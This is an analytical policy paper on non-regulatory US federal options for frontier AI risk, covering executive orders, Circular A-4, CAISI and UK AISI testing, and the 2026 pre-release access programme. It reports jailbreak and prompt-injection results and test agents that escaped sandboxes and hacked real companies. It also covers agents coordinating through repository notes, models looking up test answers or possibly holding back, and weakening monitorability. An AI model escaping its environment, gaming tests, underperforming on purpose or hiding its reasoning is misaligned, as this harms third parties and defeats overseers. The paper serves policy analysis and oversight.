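# Non-regulatory federal alternatives to binding rules on frontier AI

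## What must a federal agency consider before it regulates?

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable current general-purpose AI models. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most calls for federal action stem from concern about catastrophic harms. A model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or carry out cyberattacks that shut down power grids and hospitals. It might also act against its developer's intentions in ways that nobody manages to stop.

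The US government could respond to these risks with a binding rule, which would place a legal duty on developers and penalize breaches. It could also test models itself, arrange access to them before release, collect promises from the companies, help write technical standards, attach conditions to what it buys, or pay for safety research. These six options are non-regulatory because they aim to reduce a risk without placing a general legal duty on developers.

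An agency that prefers a rule cannot ignore non-regulatory alternatives. Since the early 1980s, as Leiserson noted in *Reforming regulation* (2026), the White House has required agencies to carry out a formal cost-benefit analysis for most economically significant regulations. The agency presents its comparison of the rule and the alternatives in a regulatory impact analysis. Because the requirement comes from the president, it binds agencies but not Congress, which can order a rule without such an analysis.

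### Executive Order 12866

*Executive Order 12866* governs what a federal agency must consider before it regulates. President Clinton signed it on September 30, 1993, replacing an earlier order of President Reagan's. It covers only rules, meaning statements of general applicability that an agency intends to have the force of law. An agency sends the draft of a significant rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that reviews regulations. OIRA ordinarily has 90 days to respond.

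Under the general philosophy in Section 1(a), agencies should issue only those rules that the law requires, that they need in order to interpret the law, or that a "compelling public need" makes necessary, with failures of private markets as the leading example. In deciding whether and how to regulate, they should weigh the available alternatives, "including the alternative of not regulating", and choose the approach with the greatest net benefits unless a statute requires another. An analyst could satisfy this by comparing the planned rule with doing nothing, without working out what else the government might do.

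Section 1(b)(3) is more demanding because it uses "shall". Each agency must identify and assess "available alternatives to direct regulation". The examples are economic incentives, such as user fees and marketable permits, and information that helps the public to choose. Fees and permits can still be binding. A company that refuses to pay a compulsory fee, or operates without a legally required permit, is breaking the law, much as it would be under an ordinary rule. The alternatives to "direct" regulation, meaning command-and-control rules, therefore include some regulation by price.

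The order's most important clause for frontier AI, section 6(a)(3)(C)(iii), applies only to the largest rules. Section 3(f)(1) defines these as rules that may have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or may materially harm a sector, competition, jobs, public safety or several other listed interests. OIRA still applied the $100 million test in its list of rules under review in mid-2026. For a rule this large, the agency must assess the costs and benefits of "potentially effective and reasonably feasible alternatives", expressly including "reasonably viable nonregulatory actions", and explain why its rule is preferable. A rule that delayed the release of frontier models by even a few weeks would probably be large enough to trigger this duty.

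That clause favours the non-regulatory options in two ways. The public, as well as the agency, can propose alternatives, so a company or a campaign group can put forward a testing programme or a research fund and expect an answer. The agency must also explain why it prefers the rule to the alternatives. But it can dismiss an option as ineffective, infeasible or not viable, and the order contains no test for any of these words.

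Under section 10, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so outsiders cannot easily force an agency to consider alternatives, and enforcement falls to OIRA. That enforcement has often been loose. The Mercatus Center (2012), a research centre at George Mason University that grades agencies' analyses, found that agencies thoroughly assess a wide range of alternatives for only a handful of major regulations. The finding is old and comes from an institution with a long-standing interest in stricter review, but it is a reason not to assume that agencies do what the order requires.

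The original 1993 order left out independent regulatory agencies, which Congress set up at some distance from the president. An amendment in February 2025 brought them in. Clark (2025), then acting head of OIRA, confirmed this in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*. A frontier AI rule from the Federal Trade Commission would therefore now require the same comparison as one from the Commerce Department.

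### Circular A-4 and its list of alternatives

Circular A-4 is OMB's guidance on how to do the regulatory analysis, including how to set the baseline, count costs and benefits, and deal with effects that nobody can price. It also lists alternatives for agencies to consider, but the list is of limited help to an analyst looking for non-regulatory options.

It has nine entries in the 2003 version. Seven of them take a rule for granted and vary its terms. An agency may consider:

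- a performance standard in place of a design standard, so that a developer must keep a risk below some level but may choose the safeguards;
- different duties for firms of different sizes, which could mean exempting small developers;
- different duties in different regions, an idea with little purchase on software that people can use anywhere;
- a stricter or a looser version of the same duty;
- another method of enforcement, such as audits in place of self-reporting;
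- a later date for compliance;
- whatever choices the statute itself leaves open.

All of these would leave a frontier developer under a legal duty. An eighth entry, market-oriented approaches instead of direct controls, has the same problem as the fees and permits in section 1(b)(3).

That leaves information measures, only some of which are non-regulatory. A government imposes nothing on a developer by publishing its own findings about a model, but it makes a rule if it orders the developer to publish them. Government testing can therefore count as a non-regulatory information measure if the results are made public. Testing whose results go only to the developer and a few officials fits the category much less well, and research funding does not fit it at all.

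*Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a question-and-answer guide on the Transportation Department's website, advises analysts to ask first whether to regulate at all. Even where a market has clearly failed, the guide lists antitrust enforcement, product liability suits by consumers and administrative compensation schemes as possible substitutes for a federal rule, along with state or local regulation for problems that stay local. These alternatives rely on other bodies of law, and none of them is a programme that an agency could set up and run to make AI models safer.

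Research funding and most public testing must therefore qualify for consideration under the executive order itself, as reasonably viable nonregulatory actions. The Mercatus Center's *Regulatory Alternatives* points out that the circular directs agencies to analyse even options outside their present legal authority where those options best fit the order's principles. An agency with no research budget or testing staff would still have reason to analyse both options, since the analysis also informs the president and Congress, who could provide the money and staff.

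The 2003 version of OMB's Circular A-4 is in force again after a brief replacement. OMB issued the original on September 17, 2003 and a much-revised version on November 9, 2023. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), the revised version was to govern proposed rules from March 1, 2024 and most final rules from January 1, 2025. On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 text, and OMB did so in February (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, 2025). The revised version therefore applied to most final rules for only weeks.

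An analysis of frontier AI would come out somewhat differently under the 2003 and 2023 versions of Circular A-4. Cordes (2026), one of the eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, describes the main changes in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. The revision lowered the discount rate, the annual percentage by which analysts reduce the value of future benefits, from a default of 7 percent. The draft proposed 1.7 percent, which Cordes thought too low. The revision also let agencies count more of the effects outside the United States, whereas the 2003 text has them focus on citizens and residents and report foreign effects separately. Both changes would have favoured action against a harm that may be years away and would cross borders, such as an engineered pandemic.

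The difference is smaller in the list of alternatives. The headings of the 2023 list include pilot projects, data collection and "nudges", which are changes in how choices are presented that steer people without compelling them. The Regulatory Group, a training and consulting firm, reproduces the headings in its course slides. A pilot testing programme would have fit this list more easily, but research funding still had no heading of its own.

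### What Executive Order 14192 adds

Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which brought back the 2003 circular, also requires an agency that proposes or issues a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones for repeal. Savings from repeals must offset the new rule's costs. From fiscal year 2026, OMB also sets a yearly allowance for the total cost of each agency's rules, and this allowance can be negative.

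Suppose a frontier AI rule would cost companies $300 million and prevent harm worth $2 billion. It would easily pass the test of Executive Order 12866. Under the newer order, the agency must still find ten regulations to repeal and $300 million in savings, and the $2 billion does not count toward those savings. If the government spent the same $300 million on a testing laboratory, it would not have to repeal any regulations or find offsetting savings.

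The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that the order effectively replaces a comparison of benefits and costs with a comparison of costs and cost savings alone. Clark maintained that Executive Order 12866 remains the primary order and that the new one has "no effect on the consideration of benefits". Clark is formally right, because an agency must still do the full analysis. But a rule now has to pass both tests, and its benefits count toward only one, which largely supports the Cato critique.

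In The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025), former OIRA analyst Stuart Shapiro describes an October 2025 OIRA memo that cuts review of deregulatory actions from 90 days to 28 and excuses agencies from quantifying certain benefits of deregulation. Neither change would apply to a new frontier AI rule. Shapiro also observes that when analysis has conflicted with a president's preferences, the preferences have almost always prevailed. An option that does well in a regulatory impact analysis may therefore still not go ahead.

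The ten-for-one requirement may be less of an obstacle than it sounds, because there are many rules to repeal. The administration's 2026 plan targets 702 federal rules, for a projected saving of $1.5 trillion (Revell, *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*, 2026). An agency can carry surplus repeals and savings into later years, and a cabinet department counts as a single agency, so a repeal in one bureau can offset a rule in another. A department that wanted an AI rule could probably find the offsets if the White House supported it, but without that support the requirement would give it an easy reason to stop.

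An agency could not easily avoid the requirement by citing national security either. The order exempts regulations that concern national or homeland security, but under Clark's narrow reading, the analysis must show that security is the rule's primary direct benefit. If the rule creates new legal duties, the agency and OIRA must also agree that there is "good cause", the legal ground for skipping public notice and comment. A frontier AI rule that went through the ordinary comment process would seem to fall outside the exemption. If Congress sets a deadline, the agency may issue the rule before finding the offsets, but it must still find them as soon as practicable afterwards.

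These requirements mostly do not apply to programmes. OMB has separate guidance for analysing federal spending, Circular A-94, which it revised in the same month as A-4 (OMB 2023). However, Executive Order 14192 defines "regulation" broadly enough to include guidance documents, policy statements and agreements between agencies. Clark narrowed this to actions that OIRA treats as significant and that impose costs. Even so, a new grant condition may need an offset if it costs recipients more than a trivial amount, and the exception for military matters does not cover guidance on government purchasing. Grants with many conditions and purchasing conditions are the two options most likely to trigger the offset requirement unintentionally. A team of government testers or a plain research grant should not trigger it.

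### One test for a non-regulatory option

Neither order defines a nonregulatory action, so this comparison treats a measure as non-regulatory if a developer can decline to take part without breaking any law, however strong the pressure to join. Any other measure counts as a binding rule, even a mild one. All six options are non-regulatory by this definition, though a small change in design would make any of them binding.

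| Option | What a developer may decline | Does declining break a law? | A version that would be a binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | To cooperate with the testers | No | A ban on releasing untested models |
| Voluntary pre-release access | To show the government a model before release | No | A penalty for release without prior access |
| Voluntary commitments | To sign | No | A statute that imposes the same promises on every developer |
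| Technical standards | To follow the standard | No | A regulation that makes the standard compulsory |
| Purchasing conditions | To sell on the government's terms | No | The same terms for sales to all customers |
| Research funding | To apply for the money or join the research | No | A compulsory levy on developers to pay for it |

The test applies only to the decision to join. A company can still face legal consequences if it signs a federal contract and then ignores the terms or, in some circumstances, if it misleads the public about its safety practices. Purchasing conditions pass the test because no developer has to sell to the government.

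The test also does not measure the pressure on a developer to agree. A developer that turns down a contract may lose a large customer, and one that keeps its models from government testers may find officials less friendly when it next needs something from them. If the consequences of refusing are serious enough, an option can work much like a mandate while remaining legally voluntary. This can be a strength or an abuse, depending on the case, and the question is sharpest for purchasing and pre-release access.

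The line also differs in places from the one in Executive Order 12866. That order exempts most rules on military matters but still covers procurement regulations, so an agency that wrote AI purchasing conditions into a regulation might have to submit an analysis of them to OIRA. Such conditions can count as a rule for the government even though a developer is free to decline them. The test used here takes the developer's position because the comparison is meant to find out how much safety the government can get without compelling anyone.

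No federal agency appears to have applied this analysis to a rule on the catastrophic risks of frontier AI. There is no draft rule with a cost estimate, and no official explanation of why a mandate would be preferable to testing, standards or research. An analyst making the kind of comparison that Circular A-4 describes therefore has to assume a rule, an agency with the authority to issue it, and a version of each alternative realistic enough to count as "reasonably viable".

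## What can government testing achieve without a power to compel?

The federal government already tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI looks for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, but it cannot demand a model, delay a release or order a change. It tests the models that developers agree to hand over and those that anyone can download.

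The case for spending public money on testing rests on a lack of information among buyers. A developer knows far more about its model than the hospital or power company that buys it, and Circular A-4 treats that kind of imbalance as a market failure. Developers publish test results, but they pick the tests. An independent check requires specialists, secure computers and questions that are new to every model, and once the results are published, rivals, buyers and agencies can all use them for free. A company that paid the full cost would capture only a small part of the benefit, and the results might reflect badly on its own product. Companies will therefore do some testing, but less than would be worthwhile for society as a whole.

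Some of the relevant knowledge is also secret. Government weapons experts know the steps at which most attempts to make a nerve agent fail, and a developer cannot get that knowledge simply by hiring people.

The information argument is weaker for catastrophic harm than for ordinary product quality. A bank that learns that a model is easy to hijack can buy a different one. But most of the people an engineered pandemic would kill are not the developer's customers, and they cannot protect themselves by choosing a different model. A test helps them only if the developer, or an official with some other power, acts on the result.

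### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, which President Biden established through a 2023 executive order. It started partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025, dropping "safety" from the name. Axios had reported that a shift towards accelerating AI was likely, but CAISI kept testing models.

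In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the directives of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan. Five of the largest American developers had agreed to let the government test their models before release, though no statute required them to.

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, became the centre's director in the spring of 2026 and was reportedly out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

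In the autumn the administration renamed the body again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had that title by September 30, 2026. Neither renaming gave the centre any power over developers.

### How an evaluation works

An evaluation of an unreleased model starts with an access agreement. A spokesperson told Axios that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are memoranda of understanding, which usually create no enforceable duty. The agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release, according to the official announcement, which the contracting-news site OrangeSlices reposted as *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

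The developer then supplies the model, often in a version with reduced or removed safeguards. A public model will normally refuse to plan an attack on a power company's network, and a tester who sees only refusals learns little about what the model could do. A criminal who found a way around the safeguards, or a spy who stole the model, would not face those refusals. Testers therefore need to measure what the model can do without safeguards and, separately, how well the safeguards hold up on the version the public will use.

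Testers usually measure cyber capability by running the model as an agent, meaning that it takes many steps on its own towards a goal. They might give it a piece of software with a known flaw and ask for a working attack, or place it inside a simulated company network and see how far it gets. The score depends partly on how much text the model may read and write, so testers set that limit in advance and keep it the same for every model.

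Biology and chemistry are harder to test realistically, because a realistic test would have the model help make a dangerous substance. Testers can instead ask the model questions to find out what it knows and how often its safeguards block sensitive requests. The tools are still new. The data company Scale AI published a chemistry test called DualChem through a partnership with the centre only on October 28, 2026, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported. A good score is also weaker evidence than a completed cyberattack, because a person who has the right answer about a toxic compound still has to obtain the ingredients and make it without being poisoned.

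Some tests must be classified because they draw on classified knowledge. The agreements allow for this, and CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across the government who take part in evaluations and give feedback. A weapons specialist can judge whether a model's answer would actually help someone build or use a weapon, which a company's own staff often cannot. But buyers and outside researchers may never see the results of classified tests.

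After testing a model, CAISI can give its findings to the developer and other agencies, and it sometimes publishes them. The developer may fix the weakness, add a safeguard, postpone the release or do nothing. OrangeSlices reports that the official term for the hoped-for outcome is "voluntary product improvements". In June 2026, the White House pressed companies hard, first over an Anthropic model and then over an OpenAI release, PBS and Semafor reported. CAISI had no authority under its agreements to apply such pressure.

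The best evidence that developers respond to voluntary testing comes from Britain. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI's closest counterpart, looks for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting past a model's safety rules. Its testers needed minutes to find one in one generation of models and several hours in the next, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to the UK government. The institute worked with the companies on their safeguards over this period, but the companies also worked on safeguards by themselves, so the comparison doesn't show how much the institute contributed. The institute could still get past the protections of every system it tested.

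### What the published evaluations found

CAISI's main public reports between September 2025 and July 2026 concern Chinese models, with American models included for comparison. The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish such evaluations. CAISI can also easily test most Chinese models without anyone's permission because they are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built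 on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

A company choosing a model can use results like these directly, and DeepSeek had little reason to pay for them. But the release does not show that any buyer changed its mind. Downloads of DeepSeek models had already risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025.

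The evaluation of a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, shows more clearly what independent testing adds. DeepSeek reported results about level with those of American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks in five fields, including software engineering and cyber tasks, and found the model about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to check that it was running the model properly. Two of the benchmarks used tasks that were not public, so the answers were unlikely to have been in the models' training data.

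| Benchmark | Public tasks? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by six or seven points on the two public benchmarks in this table and by more than thirty on the two non-public ones. The public gaps may be smaller partly because those benchmarks are easier, since models that all score around 90 percent have little room to differ. Even so, a buyer who relied on public benchmarks would have thought the models much closer than they were.

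To combine the benchmarks into one scale, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The analyst finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the observed successes and failures. On CAISI's version of the scale, each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had roughly 13 times the odds of solving any given task. If DeepSeek V4 would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time. The method assumes that a single number can describe ability in every field. This makes progress easy to track, but it could hide the fact that a model with a mediocre score is unusually good at one dangerous thing.

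The most relevant report for catastrophic risk is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to make its weights public by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on July 23. They tested the American models with safeguards switched off to compare each model's maximum capabilities.

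The ExploitBench test uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target machine. The best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

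The other test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They also noted that the simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built path to the target. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

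The institutes produced this within a week of the model's release and before the planned date for publishing the weights, which is fast enough to be useful. But they could only inform people. Moonshot had no duty to wait or strengthen its safeguards, and better safeguards achieve little once a model's weights are public. CAISI (2026) noted in its July assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however robust.

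Testing can still give defenders time to prepare. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months of most of 2025. CAISI's eight-month figure is a different measure that covers five fields. If a pre-release test found a dangerous cyber skill in an American model in January, a model with a similar skill might be free to download some time between May and August. A prompt warning would let software companies use those months to fix their products.

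Some of CAISI's published work is unrelated to catastrophic harm. The DeepSeek reports compare prices, for example, and in December 2025 CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, agreed with about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Such findings may well interest buyers and diplomats, but producing them takes up the time of a very small staff.

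### What ten million dollars a year buys

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. ABC News calls the division "tiny" and mentions departures but gives no headcount. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released.

Based on those figures, each evaluation would have cost about $500,000 if CAISI had $10 million a year for the roughly two years after its first agreements and spent all of it on testing. CAISI also does research and other work, so its own spending per evaluation was probably lower. A full analysis would add the time of the developers' engineers and of experts on loan from other agencies. Even at several times the estimated cost, dozens of evaluations would cost far less than the $100 million a year threshold for the largest rules under Executive Order 12866.

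UK AISI reports extensive research on more than 30 frontier systems in two years. One system can go through several evaluations, so this does not mean that CAISI has done more. UK AISI's approach is similarly voluntary, but it has eight times the budget. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. Its record, including the jailbreak work, is therefore a reasonable guide to what a better-funded CAISI might do. The record also suggests that funding has limits, since the larger budget has not led to a model whose safeguards the institute could not defeat.

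More federal testing would not necessarily mean more safety testing. In July 2026 NIST launched a separate programme to test AI models, and its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). An appropriation for "AI evaluation" could fund such work without making a catastrophe less likely.

### Secrecy and White House control

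On June 9, 2026, Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal, in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, the new order on voluntary access to models before release. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials behind the directive and linked the move to fears that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to continue testing internally.

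The security concern is serious because a detailed report on which model can build a working attack, and with what prompting, would help attackers as well as defenders. That justifies holding back methods and examples, but is a weaker reason for withholding overall scores. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), he supported the National Security Agency's role in testing but argued that open findings help other researchers and steer American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

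After the directive, CAISI published assessments of GLM-5.2 on July 17 and Kimi K3 six days later. The Associated Press's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" therefore cannot describe the whole period since June. But both July reports were about Chinese models, so a hospital choosing between two American models would have learned little from them. By August, according to ABC News, Congress was asking why the reports on AI systems had stopped.

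Keeping test results private weakens the information argument considerably. Private results can still help the developer fix a model and help agencies prepare, but they don't help buyers, and outside scientists cannot check them. The Associated Press drew a comparison with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, publish the data and set national standards. CAISI has never had the power to set binding standards, and if it cannot publish results either, it can influence developers only through private persuasion.

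The same November story raised a question about who directs the testers. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move there and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Six months before that, Secretary Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI.

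Critics fear that officials could alter or play down findings to suit the AI industry. Supporters of the change expect it to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the change necessary. That argument has some merit, because a warning about a dangerous model is more useful if it reaches people who can act on it the same day.

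Neither news story reports that anyone changed a finding, but officials were already giving results a political spin before the move. Lutnick introduced the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation with the words "American AI dominates". The evaluation's numbers may still be sound, and outsiders could examine them because CAISI published them. If the centre answers to officials whose job is to promote American AI, and its results on American models stay secret, nobody outside the government can tell whether those results have been softened. Publishing them would ease much of the worry about independence, even with the White House in charge.

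### What the tests can miss

Even an independent, well-funded tester can get a wrong answer, because models sometimes pass a test without having the skill it is supposed to measure. When CAISI reviewed records of its own tests on 40 cyber tasks, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up the solution online in three cases and OpenAI's o3 in one. Testers can prevent this by cutting off internet access or writing new, unpublished tasks. But real attackers have internet access, so a test without it may understate what they could do.

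Giving an agent internet access can be dangerous. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by October 1 it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, reconsidered their design and resumed most of the work. Public testing programmes therefore carry safety risks that analysts should count. The episode also revealed a danger that ordinary question sets would have missed.

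A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because a model that fails to complete an attack might succeed with better tools, a larger budget or more attempts, and attackers may be more patient than testers. The model might also have held back during the test. Testers would like to check for this by reading the reasoning that many models write out as they work, but that reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence.

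*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on properties that UK AISI tracked while testing frontier models before release. A model is "monitorable" to the extent that an overseer can catch it doing something undesirable, usually by having another AI model review its actions and written reasoning. Many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked, are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals.

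This is a problem for any policy that relies on a reassuring test result, including a law requiring every developer to pass a government test, which would depend on the same measurements. In one respect the finding also supports public testing, because the institute made it using access that developers had voluntarily given, and then published it. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that good practice by developers can help keep models monitorable. But a developer might find that a less monitorable model is cheaper or more capable. CAISI could advise the developer not to build that model, whereas a binding rule could forbid it.

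## How does the 2026 programme of voluntary pre-release access work?

Before June 2026, CAISI arranged access to unreleased models with each company separately. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up a common procedure for the models most capable of cyberattacks and put security agencies in charge of it.

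### What section 3 provides

Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to produce a test for models and terms for access to them. The group included the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's secret networks.

A model counts as a "covered frontier model" if it scores above a set threshold on a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA director decides this after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The agencies share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer may not know in advance whether its model is above the threshold, as the law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients.

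A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners get the model early so they can find and fix weaknesses in important systems before attackers have the same tool. Section 2 of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that might use covered models.

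The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to partners, not at the public launch. If a developer planned to give partners a model on September 1 and the public on October 1, the government could have it from August 2, about two months before the public launch.

Subsection (c) prevents anyone from reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. But the clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days later.

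The order leaves large gaps. Its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the programme. Section 3 also has no procedure for handling a model that turns out to be dangerous. Officials can ask the developer to delay or fix it, but the developer can refuse.

### Why the window shrank from 90 days to 30

Trump had been due to sign an almost identical order in May. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the leaked draft, which had the same classified benchmark, role for the NSA director and clause against licensing. The draft would have given the government access for up to 90 days, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine called the final order's shorter period the only substantive difference.

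Trump told reporters that he had called off the signing because the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, his AI adviser, had reportedly told him that companies were already cooperating, that federal review could slow them down and that a voluntary process might one day become mandatory. Another reason, according to Politico, was that the top chief executives could not attend. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders urged Trump to sign and asked for more oversight.

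The shorter window reduces the possible delay but does not address the fear that the process will become mandatory. It also gives testers less time. Thirty days should be enough for standard cyber tests, since UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 in a week, but it is tight for finding a serious flaw, waiting for the developer to fix it and testing the model again.

### AI agents that broke into real companies

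The agencies were still drafting the access terms in July when OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, as Rozen reported for Reuters in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026).

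Meta followed in early August, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). A contractor had misconfigured a test, leaving Meta's model with internet access. The model found a weakness in another company's service, broke in and made unauthorised changes.

OpenAI's researchers traced their incident back to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks during the evaluation of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into something like a message board, where agents shared partial attacks and handed over tasks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged in late August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

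The incidents strengthen the case for outside scrutiny of unreleased models, but this programme might not have caught them. The harm occurred during testing, and in OpenAI's case the warning signs appeared about two months before the breach. Officials who first see a model 30 days before its release to partners could easily miss such signs. Section 3 also has no procedure for reporting accidents, so the government relies on companies to disclose them voluntarily.

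### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House announced that it had finished the framework, which sets out the detailed terms of access, by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 officials went through the final version with a group of companies, but they did not plan to publish it. Most of what is publicly known about its contents comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed on the meetings.

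| Question | Executive order, June 2 | Framework, as reported in August |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Models above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
| Are open-weight models included? | The order does not exclude them | No |
| What does the government get? | Access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | A version as close to release as possible, for a 30-day review |
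| Who is involved? | The NSA director decides whether a model is covered | Officials from several offices carry out the review |
| What protections apply? | General references to confidentiality, security and intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |

Excluding open-weight models avoids burdening smaller developers, many of which publish their weights. But early access is arguably most valuable for these models, because a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. The exclusion also applies to the Chinese open-weight models that CAISI tests after release.

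Nolan reads the limits on employees' access as applying to the developer's own staff. Companies often use a new model internally before they release it, and few governance proposals have dealt with that period. If Nolan is right, a developer that joined the programme would partly lose the use of its best model for up to a month. That would reduce the chance of an internal accident but somewhat hinder the company's research.

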